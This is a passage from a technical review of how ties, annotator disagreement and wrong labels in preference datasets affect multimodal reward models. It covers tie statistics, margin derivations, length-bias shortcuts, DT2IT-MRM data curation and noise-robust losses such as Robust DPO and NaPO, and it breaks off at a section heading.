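The Chatbot Arena share is close to WildVision's 28.5%, assuming it includes "both bad" votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a much lower tie rate for Chatbot Arena, a median of 11.4% across model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. That would fit WildVision's 12.1% if Lee counted only plain ties. On these figures, users seem to call ties about as often for questions about images as for text questions.

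Lee also found that ties are more common between closely matched models. When neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Across all model pairs, the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575. This matters for reward models because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning compare answers from a single model. Preference pairs sampled from one model may contain more ties than arena data, where strong models are often compared with weak ones.

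Experts also disagree often. MultiPref is a text-only dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, more often because one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner (14.4%) than because they chose opposite winners (9.2%).

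Unlike the tie rate, disagreement between the two groups in MultiPref stayed about the same, between 48% and 51%, however closely matched the models were. This measure includes pairs with split votes. Choosing answers from models of clearly different quality should reduce ties but may do little to reduce disagreement between groups of annotators.

Lee analysed Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between two generated images made from the same text prompt. Lee excluded "no difference" votes and kept comparisons with at least ten remaining votes. In 14.2% of these 5,016 comparisons, each image received between 40% and 60% of the votes. This is only a rough estimate of how many pairs are near-ties, because even if people are evenly divided, a sample of ten votes will fall outside that range about a third of the time.

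| Data | Who labelled | Tie allowed? | Selection of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general and hallucination sections | Three authors, with two reviewers | No, ties removed | Pairs that four small models all misjudged | 932 of 3,785 kept |
| MER 2026 (video) | Three screened annotators per pair | Yes | 1,000 videos with two descriptions each | 380 kept, including one tie |
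| Align Anything | Ten annotators, with AI models involved | Not stated | 100 sampled pairs per task | Agreement 62.5% with images, 73.2% for text only |
| WildVision | Arena users | Yes, also "both bad" | Users' own questions | 12.1% ties, 16.4% both bad |
| VisionArena | Arena users | Yes, also "both bad" | Users' own questions | Both bad from 11.3% (captions) to 31.1% (homework) |
| VisionArena, expert sample | Three doctoral students | Yes | 100 user conversations | Agreement 77% without ties, 59% with ties |
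| UltraFeedback (text only) | GPT-4 | Equal scores possible | All 383,000 pairs | 17.0% ties |
| Chatbot Arena conversations (text only) | Arena users | Yes | Users' own questions | 29.4% ties |
| MultiPref (text only) | Two experts per pair | Yes | 10,461 comparisons of six models | Experts disagreed on 50.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic (generated images) | People comparing two pictures | Yes, but Lee dropped these votes | At least ten decisive votes | 14.2% near-ties |

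### How a forced choice hides ties

If annotators have no tie option, the dataset stores a winner for every tied pair. A tied pair can also be given a winner after annotation. Guo and colleagues give an example from a version of UltraFeedback that developers often use for training, in which every pair has a chosen and a rejected answer. Two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois say nearly the same thing, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but one is labeled chosen and the other rejected. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 12.1% of the pairs in this version.

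Agreement rates don't reliably reveal how many pairs are doubtful. Suppose WildVision's users had been forced to choose, and had guessed at random on the 28.5% of pairs without a winner and labelled the rest perfectly. Two such users would agree on 0.715 + 0.285 × 0.5 = 86% of pairs. That is higher than the 77% that VisionArena's experts reached with ties left out, even though more than a quarter of the pairs had no winner.

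A shared preference for longer answers would raise agreement further. If 80% of annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers, two annotators will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the ties instead of 50%. Chou and colleagues found that length influenced votes more than any other style feature they tested, especially for image descriptions, creative writing and humour. They suspect that users judge by style when both descriptions of an image are reasonable. Voters may therefore choose the longer answer in some ties even when they can vote for a tie.

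Forcing a winner can also make disagreement look worse than it is. When the two experts or the two crowd workers on a MultiPref item disagreed, Jha needed a rule to choose that group's label. When the rule counted a split as a tie, experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5% of all items. When it favoured the first answer, then the second, then a tie, the same votes gave 29.8%.

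## What each kind of doubtful pair does to the learned reward

The Bradley-Terry loss treats every recorded winner the same way, whether annotators all agreed on it or were forced to choose. How doubtful pairs affect the learned reward depends on how often the labels of similar pairs favour each answer.

Suppose annotators who compare answers A and B prefer A with probability p. Let m now stand for r(x, A) − r(x, B), whichever answer a label marks as chosen. Averaged over many labels, the loss is

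−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p. It reaches zero when σ(m) = p, so the best margin is

m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The best margin is 2.20 if nine in ten annotators prefer A, and zero if they split evenly. If all of them prefer A, the formula gives no finite margin.

The margin therefore measures how reliably people prefer an answer, which can differ from how much better the answer is. A caption with an obvious spelling mistake might lose 99% of its comparisons, which gives a margin of 4.60. A wrong count is a worse fault, but if many annotators overlook it, the caption might lose only two-thirds of its comparisons, which gives a margin of 0.69.

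The formula assumes unlimited labels, a model that can give every pair its own margin, and training that reaches the minimum loss. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so the model combines evidence from pairs it represents similarly.

### Contested pairs

If 60% of annotators prefer the short answer about the man repairing a bicycle, the best margin is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This margin fairly reflects the vote, but best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it gives everyone the short answer, including the 40% who would have preferred the long one.

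Reinforcement learning also exaggerates the split. The objective given earlier, reward minus a penalty for drift, is highest when the answering model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by 58. A pair that divides annotators evenly has a margin of zero, the same as a tie, so the reward doesn't show that they disagreed.

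### Randomly flipped labels

Now suppose each label is flipped with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label favours A either because the annotator preferred A and the label was kept, or because the annotator preferred B and the label was flipped. The observed probability is

p' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p' is 0.74, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The learned order stays the same whenever ε is below 0.5, because p' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which keeps p' on the same side of one half as p. At ε = 0.5, p' is one half for every pair and the labels contain no information. Above 0.5, the learned order reverses.

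| Share who prefer A | Margin, no flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0 |

Flipped labels shrink the margin most for strong preferences. Without flips, the margin for a 99% preference is more than twice the margin for a 90% preference, but at a flip rate of ε = 0.2 it is only 1.3 times as large. No margin can exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2, so the reward no longer reflects much of the difference between a serious error and a moderate one. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, by Li and colleagues, derives the same ceiling for image captions paired with edited copies. In its simplified model, if a share η of the original captions is right, training recovers the correct order with a margin of ln(η/(1 − η)).

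In experiments on text-only data, margins also shrink while the order of answers mostly holds. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping 10% of labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its average margin halved at a flip rate of about 16%. At ε = 0.5, picking the best of up to 64 answers with the reward model was no better than picking at random, even though its scores for the picked answers kept rising with the number of candidates.

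A larger model in the same experiment, with two billion parameters, lost half its margin only at a flip rate of about 33%. But under the formula, every margin should have halved by a flip rate of ε = 0.25, because the share that survives is at most 1 − 2ε. Each model made just one pass over the data, and the larger one had probably not reached the minimum of the loss.

Smaller margins also take more data to learn. Flips multiply the distance between the observed probability and one half by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect that distance grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with noise-free data, that is 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive growth of at least this order for text models trained with DPO and similar losses. They also show that when the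 data form two well-separated groups, the error can stay near zero until ε is close to one half. The proof covers short training runs and assumes that flips are independent.

In real data, labels are more likely to be flipped on some pairs than on others. An average flip rate of 10% could mean 10% on every pair, or 80% on one eighth of the pairs and none on the rest. In the second case, the model learns the wrong order for that eighth. For example, if annotators regularly count reflections as objects, the reward model will learn to prefer answers that count them too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies this case in text, using a flip probability that depends on the pair. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flips concentrated on close pairs did far more damage than the same number on clear ones.

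Flips also prevent any single set of scores from fitting every pair. Suppose A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, so A beats C by 4.39. With ε = 0.2, the best margins become 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, but the first two add up to 2.09, not 1.34. A scalar model has to compromise, so its margins no longer match the formula exactly, though the order still comes out right in this example.

### Coin-tossed ties and guesses

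If annotators toss a coin on an exact tie, then p = 0.5 and the best margin is zero, which is correct. On near-ties, the labels slightly understate the difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analyse this case in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, using a model in which annotators are more likely to see a tie when two rewards are close. When annotators must choose anyway, half of the tie probability goes to each answer. The learned margin then falls short of the true one by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), where a larger θ means annotators see ties more readily. At θ = 2, they see a tie in one third of exactly equal pairs, the shortfall is at most 0.22, and a true margin of 1 becomes 0.90.

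If annotators guess at random, the labels on undecidable pairs are also coin tosses, but here one answer may actually be better. If a share u of the labels on one type of question are guesses and the rest are right, the flip rate ε is u/2. If laypeople guess on 80% of chest X-ray pairs, for example, ε is 0.4 and each margin shrinks by at least four fifths, even if the reward model could have learned to read X-rays from better labels. But if a street sign is too blurred for anyone to read, the reward model can't read it either, so a margin of zero is the best it can do.

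Random labels on ties average out only over many labels. In a finite dataset they add variance, and their influence grows as the model learns the clear pairs, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is about four times as large at a margin of zero as at a margin of 2. If 20% of pairs are ties with margins near zero, and the model has already learned the other 80% to a margin of 2, the ties supply about half of the summed gradient magnitude.

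More of this cancels when more ties share a feature. Suppose that in each of 25 ties, only one answer mentions the weather. The share of coin tosses won by the weather answers will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.1, and a share of 0.6 produces a weather bonus of 0.41. With 2,500 such ties, the typical difference is 0.01 and the bonus is about 0.04. A large model that sees the data several times can also memorise the winner of each tie, which lowers the training loss without helping on new pairs.

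In simulations from *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), noisier labels made the learned rewards worse on average and made the results vary more. The average drop in performance can still be moderate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a text-only reward model scored 84.3% on a standard benchmark with its original labels, 75.7% when random labels replaced half of them, and 53.2% when all were random.

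### When doubtful labels favour one side

Annotators rarely choose at random between two equally good answers. If they pick the longer answer in 70% of these ties, length is the only thing that predicts the label, and the reward margin that best fits the labels is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the longer answer. A reward model trained only on these pairs would learn a length bonus of that size.

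Clear pairs reduce the length bonus learned from ties but don't remove it. Suppose 20% of the pairs in a dataset are ties, and the longer answer wins 70% of them. In the other 80%, the better answer wins 90% of the time and is equally likely to be longer or shorter. If the reward is a quality score plus a fixed bonus for the longer answer, the loss is lowest with a bonus of about 0.33. The reward will then be higher for the longer answer whenever the shorter one is better by less than 0.33.

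The habit changed the winner in only one in five ties compared with settling them by coin toss, or 4% of all labels. Flipping 20% of labels at random left the order of every pair intact, but these 4% reversed some. The direction of doubtful labels can matter more than their number because random errors favour each feature of the answers about equally often and partly cancel, while biased errors all favour the same one.

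Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a text-only reward model in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started from about 71,600 pairs, removed every pair that contained the format under test, and added pairs of answers that were identical except for that format, with the formatted answer always labelled as preferred. Adding roughly 500 such pairs, 0.7% of the data, raised the model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88% and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. This is close to a worst case, because the added labels all favoured the format and the rest of the data had no formatted answers to counteract them.

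Real datasets favour some features. In a set of human votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases of text-only reward models to similar imbalances in their training data. Some of the preference for length is correct, since a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers reduced the length bias but lowered overall accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted a longer answer.

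Random flips may also strengthen such a bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the flip rate went from zero to 30%, although the flips did not favour long answers. The derivation above does not predict this increase. One possible explanation is that length is easy to learn, so a model can still pick it up from noisy labels when it misses subtler signs of quality.

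### Why image data invite text shortcuts

When two captions are equally accurate, or a sign is too blurred to read, nothing in the image predicts the label. The label may still depend on the length, fluency, level of detail or style of the responses. Annotators' preferences about wording are then the only pattern a reward model can learn from those labels.

The way developers collect answers can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues, who built DT2IT-MRM, point out that chosen answers in multimodal datasets often come from stronger models, so the style of those models becomes a sign of quality. In an extreme case from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a vision-language model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and in best-of-N sampling it consistently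 picked captions with more invented content, evidently because it had learned to judge captions by who wrote them rather than by whether they were true.

Small differences in length can have unpredictable effects. In each of Li and colleagues' main training pairs, the two captions differed in one detail. Two thirds of the pairs had captions of exactly the same length, and in the rest the rejected caption was about 5% shorter. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, where length matters a great deal, a reward model trained on these pairs scored 99.8% with a two-billion-parameter backbone and 18.7% with an eight-billion-parameter one. The correlation between assigned score and length had opposite signs in the two models.

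*The Devil Is in the Details*, described earlier, is the most direct study of text shortcuts. It compares VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V with and without images. Li and colleagues used different images for training and testing, and tested every model on all three datasets. The table shows accuracy with images.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
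| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The model trained on POVID scores perfectly on its own dataset but does worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Length may be part of the reason, because the chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. Other cues in the wording must also have helped, because text-only models remained accurate on their own datasets after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test pairs. The amount of data mattered little, since training on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions instead of 79,000 lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

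Li and colleagues trained a text-only version of each full model to see how much the full model relied on wording. They split the test pairs from other datasets by whether the text-only version ordered them correctly. The full model's accuracy was 39.5 points lower, on average, on the pairs that the text-only version got wrong. Some of this gap may come from the test labels, since wrongly labelled pairs and ties labelled at random would also tend to be among those pairs.

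Their remedy trains both models side by side and multiplies the full model's loss on each pair by

w = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

where L_text and L_full are the losses of the text-only and full models on that pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 2.13 and the full model 0.13, the weight is 0.94. With the losses reversed, it is 0.06. Training thus concentrates on pairs where the image helps. After training, developers discard the text-only model, so scoring an answer costs no more than before.

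Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets. Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers on three sets of open questions about images, with GPT-4o as judge. The reweighted models did better than the standard ones in all nine comparisons. On one set, MM-Vet, choosing answers with the standard model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while choosing them with the reweighted model raised it to 44.5.

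The study did not separate doubtful pairs from valid ones, and POVID shows that shortcuts arise even where most labels are probably right. The weight should still help with one type of doubtful label. When an annotator picks a longer caption despite an error in it, the text-only model predicts the label easily. If the full model has detected the error, it does not predict the label easily, and the pair gets a low weight. When an annotator breaks a tie at random, both models predict the label about equally poorly, so the pair keeps a weight near one half.

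### Doubtful labels in the test set

Doubtful labels also change the scores by which developers compare reward models. Suppose a share t of the test pairs are ties with coin-tossed labels, and a model orders a share a of the remaining pairs correctly. It will match half of the tie labels whatever it does, so its measured accuracy is

(1 − t)a + t/2

With t = 0.2, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. Differences between models also shrink. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, which is 4 points below the 95% model's score instead of 5.

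Random wrong labels have a similar effect. If a fraction ε of the test labels is flipped, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. At ε = 0.1, a true accuracy of 95% is again measured as 86%, so readers cannot tell from the score whether a test set has 20% ties or 10% wrong labels.

Both formulas assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. If the model and the annotators share a bias, the ranking of models can change. Suppose 20% of the test pairs are ties, and annotators labeled the longer answer as better in 70% of them. A model with a true accuracy of 92% that always scores the longer answer higher in a tie gets 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 87.6%. This puts it ahead of a model with a true accuracy of 95% and no length bias, which gets 86%. Testing on held-out pairs from the training dataset makes such a change in ranking more likely,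 because the same annotators produced the training and test labels.

Such a ceiling is hard to locate, as VL-RewardBench shows. By the earlier estimate, its annotators agreed on roughly 85% of pairs. If exact ties caused all the disagreement, 30% of the pairs would be ties, and a perfect reward model would score 85% against one annotator's labels. If independent mistakes caused it, each annotator would be wrong on about 8% of pairs, and a perfect model would score 92%. The best reward model mentioned earlier had reached 83.5% by 2026, which is almost at the first ceiling but well below the second.

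## Wrong labels: their measured cost and how they are corrected

A developer who suspects that a group of pairs contains wrong labels can keep the labels, reverse them, ask another annotator to relabel the pairs, or delete the pairs. Suppose a share w of the labels is wrong, and the new annotator is right with probability a. Keeping the labels leaves a share w wrong, reversing them leaves 1 − w, and relabelling leaves 1 − a. Deletion leaves no errors but loses the information in the pairs. Reversing therefore leaves fewer errors than relabelling only when w is greater than a. If 90% of the labels are wrong and the annotator is right 85% of the time, reversing leaves 10% wrong and relabelling leaves 15%. If 60% are wrong, reversing leaves 40% wrong and relabelling still leaves 15%.

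### How DT2IT-MRM curates its data

Zhang and colleagues, who built DT2IT-MRM, used all four options. They first made their own dataset to train a reward model that could clean other people's data. For 337,000 pairs about single images, they took prompts that came with reference answers and usually had one model write all the answers to a prompt. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers twice, once side by side and once one at a time, and they kept a pair only if both scorings put the same answer first. Another 133,000 pairs compare how well two generated images fit a caption, with labels from existing human-annotated datasets.

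The study's closest thing to a test of deletion is its rule of keeping only pairs on which both scorings agree. This rule reduced 405,000 pairs to 337,000 and raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%. The deleted pairs probably included many ties as well as wrong labels, because a small change in scoring can reverse the order of two equally good answers.

Curation of an outside dataset then takes three steps:

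1. Several reward models vote on each pair, which gives an estimate of how strongly they favour the chosen answer. The estimate is negative if they favour the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues rank the negative pairs and reverse the labels of the most negative half.
2. The current reward model scores both answers in every pair. If it agrees with the label, reversed or not, the pair stays.
3. Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs. Each model judges a pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, to counter any habit of favouring one position. The majority decides the label, and a tied vote deletes the pair.

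The first step fits the arithmetic above, because reversing labels is likely to help only where wrong labels are very common, and they are most likely to be found among the pairs that several reward models reject most strongly. Pairs rejected less strongly keep their labels until the current model checks them.

Zhang and colleagues repeat the process. In each round, they clean a batch of outside datasets with the current model, add it to the existing data and train a new model. They use the new model to check the whole collection, including the initial data, and train again on the result. The first round covers RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback, and the second covers WildVision's battle data and MM-RLHF.

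### What curation changed

The ablation compares four training sets. Overall accuracy pools the 6,128 pairs in the three benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| Initial data and five uncurated datasets | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
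| After the first round of curation | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| After the second round | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

The uncurated datasets lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points, while the curated versions raised it by 1.1. The two largest training sets are almost the same size, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the 5-point gap between them.

Most of the damage was on Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies 77% of the test pairs and where accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell by 1.2 points, about one standard error. If the three benchmarks are weighted equally, the uncurated data slightly raised mean accuracy, from 81.0% to 81.7%. Compared with the initial data, the curated data raised accuracy by 4.4 points on VL-RewardBench but gave no gain on Multimodal RewardBench.

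The rise on MM-RLHF-RewardBench from 84.7% to 92.9% amounts to 14 of 170 pairs, and the added datasets included MM-RLHF itself. Zhang and colleagues removed training samples that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the same annotation project produced both MM-RLHF's training labels and the test labels. A model they trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs alone scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench but 51.2%, close to chance, on VL-RewardBench. Much of the rise therefore probably comes from training on MM-RLHF.

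Curation seems to have mainly reversed and replaced labels rather than deleted pairs. The final training set is only 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncurated one, a difference equal to 2.8% of the 472,000 pairs added. This net difference is the only evidence, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many labels they reversed, how many they replaced or how many pairs they dropped.

It also suggests that most ties stayed in the data. If just 10% of the added pairs were ties, there would be about 47,000 of them, and deletion could have removed at most a fraction of these. The rest would still be labeled with a winner, perhaps a different one from before.

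Random flips probably don't explain the damage. At flip rates below one half, they shrink the learned margins but don't change the order of answers, and 942,000 pairs should be enough to average out much of the noise. Labels that consistently favour some feature of the wording would explain the result better, as would differences in prompts and answer style. In a separate comparison, training on 50,000 pairs from the GPT-5.2 pipeline gave a higher overall score (77.5%) than training on the 942,000-pair mixture.

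A few questions could also account for much of the change. As described earlier, reward models trained on nearly identical data have scored from 18.7% to 99.8% on the safety and bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench. The ablation has only one score per benchmark, so we can't tell whether uncurated data made the model worse at judging images or changed how it treats answer length on those questions.

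The ablation supports curation as a whole but doesn't measure the harm done by wrong labels. It has no run with reversal alone, relabelling alone, or deletion of every disputed pair, and it doesn't vary the flip rate. Curation changed the labels of tied and contested pairs along with wrong ones, and relabelling also added judgements from additional vision-language models.

### Experiments that vary the flip rate

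Experimenters can isolate the effect of wrong labels by starting with labels they trust and flipping a known share of them. Im and Li did this with text, training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about the behaviour of AI models. They varied the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points, with ten runs at each rate. They avoided HH-RLHF, a popular human-labelled dataset, because earlier work estimates that 25–30% of its labels are already wrong.

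Wrong labels reduced accuracy less when the model could better tell the two classes of statement apart. Im and Li measured this separation as the distance between the classes' average internal representations, which was 18.3 for one set and 5.1 for the other. Accuracy held up to a larger flip rate on the first set, but on the second it soon began to fall almost linearly towards one half. DPO and two related losses gave the same pattern.

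Separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the harder set, it was 3.3 for a smaller Llama model (three billion parameters) and 7.2 for an instruction-tuned version of the larger one. The smaller model tolerated flipped labels worst and the instruction-tuned model best. By the same reasoning, a vision-language model that represents a reflected bicycle almost exactly like a real one would tolerate few wrong labels about reflections. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and, if it is low, choosing a noise-aware loss.

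In real data, errors cluster on certain pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies this with simulated robots. A reward model learns from comparisons of two short stretches of movement, and the robot then learns to move by maximising the reward this model predicts. A script labels each pair correctly from the true reward, and the experimenters then reverse 10% to 40% of the labels. Performance is the robot's return, the total true reward it collects.

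The main algorithm, RIME, keeps labels that are plausible given its reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. The table shows average returns over five runs for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Which labels are reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
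| Pairs that the reward model scores almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that rank high on a mix of both | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the robot still learned something when the flips were random, but nothing when they fell on the pairs hardest for the reward model. In the second case, every pair below a cut-off had its label reversed, so the errors could not cancel out as random guesses do.

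The pattern was weaker for other robots. When 30% of labels were flipped, a walking robot, Walker, had a return of 498 with flips on nearly equal pairs and 363 with random flips. Across three robots, four flip rates and eight kinds of clustered error, clustered flips gave a lower return than random flips in 65 of 96 comparisons. Standard deviations often exceeded 100 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

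Li and colleagues also tested three algorithms with no explicit denoising step, and argue that these often beat RIME. On HalfCheetah, at least one of the three usually did. But on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, RIME had a higher final return than all three in 20 of 28 settings with clustered errors, according to their own tables. An algorithm designed for random flips can fail badly on clustered ones, but this evidence doesn't show that it is generally worse than using no explicit denoising.

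Another test used real errors by vision-language models. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compared pairs of images from CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and picked the image closer to the goal. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with labels flipped at random at each model's error rate. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Annotator | Wrong labels | Return with its labels | Return with random flips at the same rate |
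|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

Training on the smallest model's labels still succeeded even though almost half of them were wrong, while training on labels randomly flipped at that rate failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's errors were on similar images, where the pole leaned at nearly the same angle and choosing the wrong one mattered little. The two larger models' labels, however, gave worse results than random flips at the same error rates, though the comparison is weak because each had only one run. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, between 29.6% and 46.3% of the labels were wrong, and training failed with every model's labels.

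The CartPole result seems to conflict with *Aligning to Illusions* because the two studies measure different things. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flips on close pairs did more damage than flips on clear ones. An accuracy test counts a reversed close pair as a full error, whereas the return in CartPole depends on how much worse the chosen movement is. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know which pairs they affect and what the reward model is for.

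Knowing where the errors are helps a great deal. In an experiment on Walker, Li and colleagues knew that errors were concentrated in the most similar pairs, so they dropped those pairs. When they also knew the flip rate and dropped that share of pairs, returns were consistently higher than with RIME alone. Developers of real datasets rarely know the flip rate or where the errors are concentrated.

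Neither study trained a vision-language reward model. Their results are evidence about the kind of problem wrong labels cause, but the accuracy lost at a given flip rate could be quite different on image data.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the loss. Write m for the margin of the labelled winner and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss. Robust DPO, proposed by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, replaces it with

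ℓ_robust(m) = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the flip rate. To see why, take a pair whose correct label gives margin m. With probability 1 − ε the training label is correct and the loss is ℓ_robust(m). With probability ε it is reversed and the loss is ℓ_robust(−m). In the average of the two, the terms in ℓ(−m) cancel and exactly ℓ(m) remains. Training on noisy labels then has the same expected loss as training on clean ones.

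The correction undoes the shrinkage derived earlier. If 90% of annotators prefer an answer and ε is 0.2, the observed share is 74%, and the ordinary loss gives a margin of 1.05. The robust loss recovers the original share, (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and with it the original margin of 2.20.

This works only if the developer knows ε. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.1, which gives an observed share of 82%, but the developer sets ε to 0.2. The formula then converts the observed share to (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.03. A probability can't exceed one, so no finite margin minimizes the loss, and training pushes the scores apart without limit. A single average ε also can't correct errors that cluster on certain pairs.

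Label smoothing is a milder alternative that uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m). The best margin under this loss is finite even if all labels agree, which stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label. But smoothing further shrinks the margins that wrong labels have already reduced, instead of restoring them. In the example with a 74% observed share, smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers the best margin from 1.05 to 0.59.

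NaPO takes another approach and reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, designed it for vision-language models that write answers. The loss is

ℓ_NaPO(m) = (1 − σ(m)^q) / q

with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − σ(m), and the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to one. Flips at rate ε then turn the expected loss into ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − σ(m)), which favours the same reward model as the clean loss for any ε below one half. Nobody needs to know ε.

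The slope of each loss shows how hard a pair pushes to widen its margin.

| Margin m | Ordinary loss | Robust loss, ε = 0.2 | NaPO, q = 0.5 | NaPO, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

At m = −4, the model assigns a very low probability to the label being correct. The ordinary loss still produces a large gradient towards the label, and the robust loss produces an even larger one, which correct labels on other pairs are meant to offset. NaPO with q = 1 gives the pair almost no gradient. It would do the same for a correct label that the model has badly misjudged, which is why training with a high q is slow. Ties near m = 0 get the largest gradient at q = 1, so NaPO offers little protection against them.

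Zhang and colleagues built their noisy pairs from RLAIF-V by having a model answer with either the image or the question hidden, then using these answers as the rejected ones. Some of these answers are good by luck, as when a model that cannot see the picture correctly says that a bear is brown. In a hand-checked sample of 100, the lucky answers tended to have smaller margins. The method therefore raises q when margins are small, but it sets q from the average margin of a whole batch, not separately for each pair.

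Replacing NaPO with ordinary DPO on the same data lowered a score for resisting commonsense bias from 58.9 to 43.4 and a score for resisting language habits from 44.0 to 32.2. The share of responses with invented objects rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. When only the answers written without the image served as extra rejected answers, NaPO scored higher than DPO on language habits (36.4 versus 29.9) but lower on commonsense bias (40.4 versus 44.7). NaPO's loss depends only on the margin, so the same loss could train a scalar reward model, but these experiments tested answering models.

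### Separating reversed labels from ties

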